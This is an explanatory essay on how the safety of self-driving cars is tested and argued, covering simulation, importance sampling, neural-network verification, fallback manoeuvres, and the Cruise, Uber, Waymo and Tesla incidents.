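On a test track, engineers can pull a dummy out from behind a real van and check whether the car stops. The tyres, brakes and sensors are real, so a track test is good evidence of stopping distance and response time. But each run takes minutes to set up, which limits the number of runs. After 59 successful stops in a row, the engineers could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the car fails less than 5 per cent of the time with that dummy, van and weather.

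Recorded drives offer far more variety. In a log replay, engineers run new software on old sensor recordings and compare its output with what was there. They can measure how soon a new model detects each of thousands of real pedestrians, and repeat the test overnight after every retraining.

However, a replay cannot show what would have happened next. Suppose the recorded car passed a van at 40 km/h, and the new software would have slowed to 30 km/h. After two seconds the new car would be 5.6 metres further back, but the recording still shows the view from the old position. The other road users in the recording don't respond to the new car either. To find out whether the car would have stopped, engineers need a closed-loop simulation, which calculates each new camera image from the car's last action. Closed-loop tests can also reveal small steering errors that build up, which an end-to-end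 model may make even if it scores well on recorded images.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that measuring a model's accuracy, the variety of its test inputs, or how much of the network the tests activate gives limited evidence about the safety of the whole machine. A car whose model detects nearly every pedestrian is still unsafe if its planner discards detections that last less than half a second.

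### Sampling rare events

Simulated driving is cheap, but most of it is uneventful. Engineers can save time by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for the exaggeration, a method called importance sampling. If f(x) is the probability of situation x on real roads and g(x) is its probability in the simulation, each simulated run gets the weight

w(x) = f(x) / g(x)

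The estimated probability of a crash is the sum of the weights of the runs that ended in a crash, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose that in one of every 1,000 events where a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the sun is low and the pedestrian is wearing dark clothing. The engineers simulate 10,000 events and include this hard combination in half of them. They weight each hard run by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and each easy run by 0.999/0.5, or about 2. If the car hits the pedestrian in 100 hard runs and no easy ones, the estimated collision rate is 100 × 0.002 / 10,000, or one in 50,000 events. With ordinary sampling, the engineers would have needed about 5 million runs to see 100 collisions.

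The estimate is less certain than it looks, because a single collision in an easy run would add 2/10,000 to it, making it eleven times as high. After 5,000 easy runs without a collision, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that the car hits fewer than 6 pedestrians in 10,000 easy events, a limit thirty times the estimate. They would need about 300,000 easy runs to bring that limit down to one in 100,000. This is feasible in a simulator, but engineers can easily neglect the easy runs when all the crashes seem to come from the hard cases.

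The weights also depend on how often conditions occur in the real world, which someone has to measure. If low sun and dark clothing coincide five times as often as the engineers assumed, the true risk is about five times their estimate. If the simulation leaves out children on scooters, weighting can't correct for the omission.

### Is the simulator realistic?

Companies increasingly build simulators from their own learned models, often called world models. A world model trains on video and other sensor data, then generates new scenes that respond to the car's actions. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* reports that Waymo says its model can produce situations as rare as a tornado or a wandering elephant. But if the simulated camera detects people more easily than the real one does, even a million successful stops in simulation provide very little evidence that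 the real car would stop.

Engineers usually check a simulator's realism with a paired test, in which they drive a real car through a scene, reproduce the scene in the simulator, and compare how the car behaves in each. Waabi, which develops self-driving software, reports a "realism score" of 99.7 per cent from its own paired testing method. Its founder, Raquel Urtasun, told Axios that the score reflects how closely the robotaxi's driving in the real world matches its driving in simulation. She also thinks companies should have to prove that their simulators are realistic before regulators rely on simulated driving tests. Other companies do not publish similar measurements, so nobody can say whether 99.7 per cent is unusually good.

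A high average can also hide the errors that matter most. If a pedestrian stepped out in one of every 500 scenes, a simulator could be wrong in all of those scenes and right in the rest, and average 99.8 per cent accuracy. How accurate a simulator must be depends on the claim it is used to support. In the van example, a simulated camera that responded 0.1 seconds faster than the real one would make the simulated stopping distance 0.8 metres too short, using up two-thirds of the safety margin. Testers also cannot stage a real tornado to check the simulated one against it.

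Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that using simulated data both to build world models and to validate them is "the ultimate in hubris" and will lead to deaths. Koopman objected similarly: "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Waymo replied by citing its crash record, which is direct evidence about its cars but only indirect evidence about its simulator. The criticism is hard to answer if a company checks generated scenes only against other generated scenes, but it is much weaker if engineers use the simulator to predict the results of track tests that its developers have not seen, and publish how often the predictions were wrong.

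### Proving properties of neural networks

Unlike a test, which covers an individual case, a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes the usual property to prove, which is that for every input x in a set X, the network's output F(x) lies in an allowed set A. For example, X could contain every version of one photograph in which no pixel has changed by more than 1 per cent, and A could contain every output that includes "pedestrian".

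A verifier runs a whole range of inputs through the network at once. If one unit in the network computes 2a − b, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, its result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. These ranges can become much too wide. If x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a verifier that treats the two x's as unrelated gets a range from −1 to 1. Better verifiers keep track of such links, and split the input range when the answer is still unclear. Splitting the range of x into ten equal pieces narrows the result to between −0.1 and 0.1. But splitting each of five inputs into ten pieces produces 100,000 combinations, and a camera image has far more than five inputs.

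Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. This is impressive, but the problems are far smaller than the ones a robotaxi company faces:

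| Network | Size | Inputs to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | About 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | Ranges of values describing the aircraft |
| Simplified object detector | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | Limited pixel changes to one image |
| Classifier of indoor objects | Up to 7.4 million parameters, images of 32 × 56 pixels | Camera movements of, for example, 0.01 mm |
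| General image classifier | 138 million parameters | Changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 values of an image |

A success rate of 94 per cent in the competition does not carry over to the networks in cars, because the entrants propose the problems and vote on which ones to include, and the winning team proposed several of them. Bloomfield and Rushby note that techniques for guaranteeing robustness have not scaled to a self-driving car's object detector.

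Networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in each pixel. It classified 83.5 per cent of a standard set of small images correctly, but researchers could prove the answer both correct and stable for only 66 per cent. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

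Verifiers can have bugs too. Eight of the thirteen programs in the competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner did so once, the program in fourth place 94 times, and an unfinished newcomer 955 times. The organisers hope to eventually require verifiers to output proofs that another program can check. Rounding is another problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while the computer running the network rounds its results.

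### Why "this is a pedestrian" resists proof

For the van claim, X would have to contain every image that shows a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, but nobody can define that set in terms of pixels. Zheng and colleagues observe that safety requirements concern objects, distances and movements, whereas the network receives only numbers from a sensor. If engineers could write an exact rule for which images show pedestrians, they would hardly need a learned model to detect them.

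Researchers therefore prove something narrower, usually that tiny changes to one labelled photograph don't change the model's answer. This property is called robustness, and a robust answer can still be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that robustness "is not the topic we really care about", because safety requires accurate perception.

*Hermes' Seal* (2026) has a car prove that its perception model meets set accuracy thresholds on a fixed collection of images and detects every object marked as safety-critical, including pedestrians. Even a flawless proof depends on a person's choice of which objects to mark, and it doesn't show that the car will detect a pedestrian who isn't in those images.

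A third method uses a second neural network to generate the images. In one of the competition's problems, the generator receives a distance and produces a picture of a vehicle that far ahead. The verifier then checks whether another network estimates that distance correctly from the picture. Because the generator has only five inputs, the verifier can cover a range of distances and surroundings. But the proof covers only the pictures the generator produces, so someone still has to show that a real camera would produce similar ones.

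### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If engineers cannot prove that the model will be right, they can try to detect when it is likely to be wrong. A detector of unfamiliar inputs scores how much each image differs from the training data, and the car slows down when the score passes a threshold.

Such detectors can raise many false alarms because unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar scenes and 1 per cent of familiar ones. In 100,000 scenes, it flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 999 of the 99,900 familiar ones, so 91 per cent of its alarms are false. With a higher threshold, the detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more unfamiliar scenes. It is also little help with the van, because a van parked at the kerb is a familiar sight.

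Conformal prediction attaches a margin of error to the model's output. Engineers collect n examples that the model did not train on and measure its error on each. To be wrong with probability at most ε, they sort the errors from smallest to largest and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the margin. With 999 examples and ε = 0.01, that is the 990th error. If that error is 0.6 metres, the planner can assume that the next pedestrian is within 0.6 metres of her estimated position, and that assumption will be wrong at most 1 per cent of the time.

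The guarantee requires no knowledge of how the model works, which makes it attractive for models that people can't interpret. But it assumes that the new case and the collected examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have come is equally likely. That assumption fails if the examples come from summer and the car is driving in snow. It also fails for successive video frames, because each closely resembles the one before.

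Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average. If 5 per cent of pedestrians wear dark coats, the margin could fail for one in five of them and never for anyone else, and the overall error rate would still be 1 per cent. If the engineers collected data only on pedestrians the model had detected, the margin would not cover those the model missed. Very small error rates also require a lot of data, at least 999,999 examples for an ε of one in a million. Zheng and colleagues describe newer work in which the error bounds depend on the state of the machine, which could give a planner wider margins where perception is poorer.

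### Can a model's reasons serve as evidence?

Some researchers use interpretability tools to look for patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to something a person would recognise, such as a pedestrian. They can then suppress the pattern and see whether the car still brakes. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge progress in linking concepts to groups of artificial neurons, but consider it some way from the understanding that a safety case needs.

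For now, these tools are more useful for finding possible weaknesses than for ruling them out. If engineers find that a model's "pedestrian" pattern responds strongly to the white stripes of a crossing, they have good reason to test the model on people who cross elsewhere. If they find no such problem, the model may still have a weakness they did not look for.

Other driving models explain their actions in words, such as "slowing down because the van may hide a child". This explanation may not describe what made the car slow down. If the developers trained the model on explanations that people wrote after watching recorded drives, it learned to produce text that sounds right for the scene. That training doesn't ensure that the same calculation produces both the text and the braking.

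Engineers can test the link by changing one thing at a time in a simulator. If they remove the van and the car still slows at the same spot, the van was probably not the cause, or at least not the only one. If they replace the van with a low wall that could not hide anyone and the car stops slowing, the explanation becomes more credible. They have to repeat this for many scenes, because an explanation that is accurate for vans may be wrong for buses.

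An explanation is also useful if another part of the car can check it. If the explanation is "Braking for a person 9 metres ahead", a laser scanner can confirm whether something is there. Bloomfield and Rushby include explanations among the ways to reduce the trust that engineers place in learned perception. However, the check works only when the model has detected something, because a model that misses a pedestrian produces no explanation that mentions her.

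### Trust the model less, or learn more about it?

Bloomfield and Rushby want the safety case to rely on the learned model as little as possible. They would surround it with simpler systems, ending with conventional ones that engineers can fully analyse. They accept that this is difficult in a car, because the simpler systems also have to perceive the road, and one without learned perception may brake crudely or too often. They therefore think some work on the model itself is necessary.

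The safety researchers Burton and Herd, whose model Nolte and colleagues adopt, focus on uncertainty in the argument. They ask whether the developers have described the range of possible situations well enough, whether the data cover that range, and whether the AI model performs well enough across it. For the van claim, the developers would need to know how fast children run into roads, whether their data include enough examples of this, and how late the AI model detects the children. Nolte and colleagues stress that only the last two questions are specific to AI. The makers of a car with software written entirely by hand would also need to know how fast children run.

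This approach gives developers a practical list of what to find out, but it may never produce enough confidence, because some uncertainty about the open road always remains. Bloomfield and Rushby's approach can provide much stronger assurance, but only where a simple guard is enough.

In the van example, the engineers can combine the two by lowering the speed. Slowing from 30 km/h to 20 km/h increases the time the model has to detect a pedestrian who steps out 8 metres ahead from about 0.3 seconds to one second. A conventional program with a laser scanner could enforce the lower speed beside any tall object near the lane, without recognising it as a van. The engineers would still need data on how often the model takes longer than a second, but a one-second limit is much easier to meet than 0.3 seconds.

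## What should a car do when it can no longer drive?

An automated car can slow down beside a parked van only while its sensors and brakes work. It has to end the trip by itself after a serious fault, or when ice or fog takes it outside its operating domain, the conditions it was designed to drive in. It does this through a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a minimal risk condition. SAE International defines that condition as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

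*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons why a car may be unable to continue driving. Some arise inside the car, such as a software error, a loss of internal power or a passenger who interferes violently. Others come from outside, such as flash ice, a landslide or a bank of fog. The reason limits what the car can do next. A car on ice cannot brake hard, and one that has lost its side cameras cannot safely cross two lanes to reach the hard shoulder.

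### Three places to stop

| Choice | Advantage | Main danger | What must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Ends the trip soonest | Another vehicle may hit the car from behind, and it blocks the road | Brakes, and enough steering to stay in the lane |
| Pull over | Takes the car out of moving traffic | The car may hit someone on the way to the kerb | Brakes, steering and a view to the side and rear |
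| Drive on to a safer place | Avoids stopping in a tunnel or at a junction | A second fault may occur on the way | Nearly everything, though perhaps at a lower speed |

Braking in a straight line is the simplest response to build, but it can be dangerous even in a city. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), Brettin, Salem and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked while another vehicle followed it. The response was unsafe under that study's assumptions. They argue that a car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre only if it takes account of its surroundings, so a car that brakes blindly can reach a minimal risk condition only by luck.

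The danger seems to be smaller once a car has stopped on a city street. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) covers an investigation of Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors mostly owned. NHTSA found that the risk from a stranded car depended heavily on where it stood and how visible its hazard lights made it. None of the strandings it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury. But NHTSA also found that Cruise cars had contributed to ten crashes involving hard braking, four of which injured cyclists, pedestrians or other vulnerable road users. Cruise ran a city taxi service, so these findings are weak evidence about a car that stops on a motorway.

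### Seeing and steering after the fault

A car travelling at 29 m/s (104 km/h) that brakes gently, at 2 m/s², takes 29/2 = 14.5 seconds to stop and covers 29²/(2 × 2) = 210 metres. If it is pointing one degree off line and nothing corrects the steering, it ends up 3.7 metres to one side, about the width of a motorway lane.

Braking at 8 m/s² would cut the stop to 3.6 seconds and 53 metres but shift the danger to the people behind. Suppose the next driver is travelling at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². To avoid a collision, that driver needs a gap of about 61 metres if the automated car brakes hard, but less than 4 metres if it brakes gently. The gentle stop is much safer for the people behind, provided the automated car can still sense the road and steer for 14.5 seconds.

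To stop safely after a fault, the car needs a second way of doing whatever the fault has interrupted. It needs two braking systems, either of which can stop it, and two steering motors. It also needs two power supplies, separated so that a short circuit in one does not drain the other. A second computer must take over almost at once, because at motorway speed the car travels nearly 15 metres in half a second. The sensors need overlapping views and separate connections, because if every camera feeds the same computer, the car loses them all when that computer fails.

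The second computer can be simpler if the main one calculates the escape path in advance. While it is working, the main computer can calculate a path several times a second, for example to the hard shoulder, and store the latest one on the second computer, which follows it after a fault. The second computer also needs some live sensing to check that the path is still clear, because other traffic keeps moving. During a 14.5-second stop, a lorry joining the motorway at 20 m/s travels 290 metres.

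Brettin and colleagues would use such a dedicated backup to decide where a car may go. Their example is a car that cannot handle roadworks and asks a remote driver to steer it through. If the connection drops halfway, the remote driver loses control and the car's own software is outside its operating domain. They would allow the car into the roadworks only if an onboard system could bring it to an adequate stop there without the connection.

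Even a good backup should only have to work briefly. A backup that fails once in 10,000 hours has about a 4 in 10 million chance of failing during a 14.5-second stop. During a 20-minute drive to a depot, the chance is about 3 in 100,000, roughly eighty times as high. A car can reasonably keep driving after a minor fault, or for the few hundred metres to the end of a tunnel, but it should not cross the city on its last working brake system.

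Cruise built this trade-off into its cars. After a serious crash, Cruise (2024) released a technical analysis describing the cars' five "degraded states", ranked by how much driving ability remains.

| State | What is wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault that needs servicing | Works until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
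| 3 | A fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Uses the secondary system to slow down gradually and steer clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

A car that has lost more of its abilities may have to stop in a worse place. This is tolerable on a street with a 25 mph limit, where braking at 4 m/s² stops the car in less than three seconds and 16 metres. On a motorway, state 5 could leave the car stationary in the fast lane, so a car for motorways needs a secondary system that can steer it to the shoulder even after the main system has failed completely.

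### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

The degraded states cover malfunctions that the car detects in itself, but nothing had malfunctioned in Cruise's worst crash. Cruise commissioned two reports on the crash, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel about the company's dealings with regulators and a technical one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He warns that parts of Exponent's report are heavily redacted, and recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

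At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light in San Francisco next to a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The Cruise car had already been tracking her for about 30 seconds. It predicted that she would leave its lane in time, and sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still crossing that lane. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down or take other action for a pedestrian on a crossing.

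The woman left the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The Cruise software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they might hit each other.

The Nissan threw her into the Cruise car's lane. When she landed, the Cruise car was about 6.5 metres from the point where it would hit her. Half a second later it started to brake and steer away, but it had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her. Its left front wheel ran over her.

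Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian if it had applied the brakes the moment she landed. It also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, because she landed 0.78 seconds before the impact and people take at least 1.1 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison, first accepting that the car may accelerate towards a pedestrian because a computer can be confident that she will move, and then excusing the late braking because a human would have been no quicker.

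The car's response after the impact depended on which side of the car had made contact. The collision detector determined this from tracking data recorded just before the crash, when the laser scanners were detecting only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The detector placed her beside the car and reported a side impact. The program would have ordered an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but for a side impact it ordered the car to pull over in the outermost lane.

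The car was already in that lane, so it could have stayed where it was. But the edge of the lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software rejected the position. After standing still for about a twentieth of a second, the car set off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over.

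A fault monitor ended the manoeuvre because one rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others. The woman's legs had caused the difference, but the monitor classified it as a malfunction. The car entered a degraded state and came to rest 8.8 seconds after hitting her. If the monitor had not ended the manoeuvre, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. One of its side cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software never identified them as belonging to a person.

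Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers all 950 units that ran the driverless software. Cruise estimated that the flaw could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles by then, so even at the higher rate, the chance of such a collision was only about 40 per cent. The software update would have kept the car stationary after the impact. NHTSA closed its investigation after Cruise had shut down (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

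### A fallback needs a correct picture of the failure

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The brakes and steering worked, and the car pulled over as programmed, so a second steering motor would not have helped the pedestrian. The fallback itself performed inadequately because it relied on the same tracking data that had just lost her. One perception failure therefore led to both the late braking and the wrong response afterwards.

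Engineers could have looked for this weakness by injecting faults. In a simulator, they could have put a pedestrian under the front bumper, deleted her from the list of tracked objects and checked whether the car stayed still. They could also have tested the pull-over maneuver with errors in the map.

Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car should not move until it has established where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone underneath it, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff. He suspects that Cruise designed its cars to pull over so readily because stranded robotaxis had drawn intense criticism. But moving at the wrong moment can maim someone, whereas an unnecessary stop delays traffic. If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should move only when it is at least 99.9 per cent sure that nobody is underneath.

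On city streets, NHTSA's findings about stranded cars support Koopman's rule. On a motorway, waiting in the lane exposes the passengers and anyone on the road to a second crash, so the car may have to decide quickly. This time pressure makes it much more valuable to have sensors that can detect a person close to the bumper or under the floor.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, many robotaxis in the same city had the opposite problem and stayed put when they should have moved. A fire at an electricity substation had caused a power cut, according to Tech Newsday's *Waymo suspends San Francisco robotaxi service after power outage* (2025). The power cut began at about 1:09 p.m., according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025), and affected about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of the utility's total in the city. Traffic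 lights went dark at major junctions. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gave the company's explanation three days later. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to worsen the congestion. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

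Mission Local (2025) reported that Waymo suspended its service in the city a little after 7 p.m., nearly six hours after the power went out. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. The cars were back on the road on Sunday afternoon. Waymo did not say how many cars had stopped in traffic or for how long.

The company announced that it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised better emergency plans and updated training for the emergency services. Fewer requests should shorten queues, but cars that send fewer requests also make more decisions on their own at junctions where other drivers may not stop. The information also has to reach the car, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had knocked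 out cellular networks too. A safer design would let each car infer a power cut itself, for instance after passing several dark traffic lights in a row.

### When the whole fleet stops

Whether a car can safely stop in traffic depends partly on whether other vehicles can get round it. If each of a city's 800 robotaxis stopped in traffic once every 500 hours and waited ten minutes for help, there would usually be no stranded car in the city, provided the stops were independent. But if a power cut stopped 5 per cent of the fleet, 40 cars would be stranded at the same time, many at the busiest junctions. Two cars side by side can block a street that one alone would only narrow, and the crews who come to move them get stuck in the same traffic.

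In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith points to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also wants SAE International to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He argues that a car that pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not may deserve to be classed as Level 3 rather than Level 4.

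Restarting the cars may be as hard as stopping them safely. Kröger and Brettin point out that European rules let a fully automated car leave its minimal risk condition only after the car's own checks, a person or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. An ISO standard always requires human interaction before the car resumes. That precaution is sensible for one car after a collision, but if hundreds of cars stop at once, they must all wait their turn for a person to respond. Kröger and Brettin also find no detailed rules on how to move a car whose fault nobody can fix on the spot.

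Emergency services bear much of the burden. According to Koopman, Cruise cars had repeatedly interfered with emergency responders in San Francisco before the 2023 crash. Waymo says that during the power cut, police had to direct traffic by hand and the city's emergency management department advised people to stay at home. The company said it paused its service partly to keep emergency routes clear, but did not report whether any of its cars had delayed an ambulance or fire engine.

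A fleet operator can prepare for this in ways a single car cannot. It can stop sending cars into an affected area, have cars already there park on side streets while they can still drive, and suspend service once a set number are waiting for help. Smith wants companies to plan with local officials for lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and blocked roads. Some disruption is easier to foresee than a substation fire because it happens during scheduled events. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* also lists traffic disruption involving Waymo cars during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks.

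## Can a person serve as the failsafe?

Designers often rely on a person, either the driver or a remote operator, to take over when a car meets a situation it cannot handle. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave the classic reasons for doubting that this will work. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who then has to handle rare, difficult cases after long periods with little to do.

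Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial process plants. An experienced operator could move a process smoothly to a new setting, while a novice made it swing back and forth around the target. Skills fade with disuse, so an expert who has only monitored the process for months may perform like a novice, and usually has to take over when something is already going wrong. Operators also need to know what the process has just been doing. Some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, which is longer than anyone has in an emergency.

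Bainbridge also concludes that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She bases this on studies like that of the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a pointer move round a dial and report its occasional double jumps. A driver on a busy street has more to look at than a pointer, so the half-hour limit may not apply to cars.

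A more reliable car gives its driver less reason to watch. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 hours and its driver catches nine out of ten, so one goes uncaught every 10,000 hours. The maker then reduces the mistakes to one every 10,000 hours, but the driver relaxes and catches only half of them. One now goes uncaught every 20,000 hours, so a tenfold improvement in the software has only halved the rate of uncaught mistakes. If the driver stops watching altogether, that rate returns to one every 10,000 hours, the same as before the improvement.

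### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had kept changing its label for her. Uber had fitted its experimental driving system to a Volvo XC90 and employed an operator to sit at the wheel and supervise. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph, and the operator had looked down about 6 seconds before the impact.

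| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What it expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path for her |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Assumed she was stationary, then that she was travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between the same two assumptions |
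| 2.6 | Bicycle | Made the same two assumptions again |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman walking across the road, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It usually assumed that new objects were standing still. Uber had also not designed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators had occasionally encountered people doing so.

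Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not sound an alert when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software could not prevent the crash within its braking limits, and Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

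Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. By a rough calculation, if it had braked fully at the 1.2-second mark and the brakes had needed 0.3 seconds to engage, it would have hit her at 20 mph instead of 39. The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled while its system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, its system avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. Volvo was evaluating its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre's track test also found that the car either avoided a dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

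With both automatic safeguards held back, only the operator could have prevented the crash. She had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, and looked up about a second before impact. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman and braked 0.7 seconds after. At 44 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 57 metres to stop, so she would have had to notice the danger about three seconds before impact to stop in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time.

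The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had a camera facing the operator but did not use it effectively to check on her. Uber had also cut its crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019). The operator had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received an award for her work, so inexperience doesn't explain the crash. The crash fits Bainbridge's account well, except that the operator's attention failed long before half an hour had passed. Her longest look away from the road, 26.5 seconds, came more than 23 minutes before the crash.

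Uber later changed the frequency of its own radar so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also phased out the one-second delay and updated the software to keep an object's recorded path when the object's classification changed.

### Supervising a Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, gives ordinary customers much the same job the operator in Tempe had. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver is responsible for everything the car does. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating whether the system breaks traffic laws in ways that leave drivers too little time to intervene. According to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the investigation covers about 2.9 million vehicles. It started with 58 reported incidents, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

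Most of the reports concern cars that drove through a red light or entered a lane for oncoming traffic. A driver has a much better chance of stopping a car from running a red light if it had already stopped there. If the car then accelerates at 2 m/s² and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, it moves just over two metres before the driver brakes, and firm braking stops it within another metre. If a car travelling at 20 m/s crosses the centre line when an oncoming car at the same speed is 80 metres away, they will meet in two seconds. After the same reaction time, the driver of the car that crossed the line has half a second to steer back.

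NHTSA reports that some of the cars that ran red lights had first come to a complete stop. An attentive driver might have prevented those incidents. It also reports that other cars changed into an opposing lane and gave the driver little notice or opportunity to intervene, so blaming the driver's inattention makes less sense in those cases. The 58 incidents are weak evidence of how often either kind of incident happens, because many are owners' complaints and nobody knows how many similar events went unreported.

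The investigation has moved slowly. By December 2025 the number of documented violations had risen to 80, according to Electrek (2026). That month, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for data, most of it due on 19 January. According to NHTSA (2026), Tesla replied that it still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could review about 300 a day. NHTSA moved the last deadline to 17 April in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published in October, lists no recall or other later step in this investigation.

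In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles. The agency is examining whether the system detects when glare, dust or fog obscures its cameras, and whether it then warns the driver. Without a warning, the driver may keep trusting the system while its cameras are obscured.

### Can a camera keep drivers attentive?

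Since 2024 Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes to monitor drivers. Its owner's manual says this monitoring does not work if the camera is covered, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Digital Trends reports that in July 2026 someone in British Columbia filmed a Tesla driver who wore large sunglasses and appeared to be asleep at about 100 km/h, with two children in the car. Other owners have reportedly fooled the camera with plastic doll heads.

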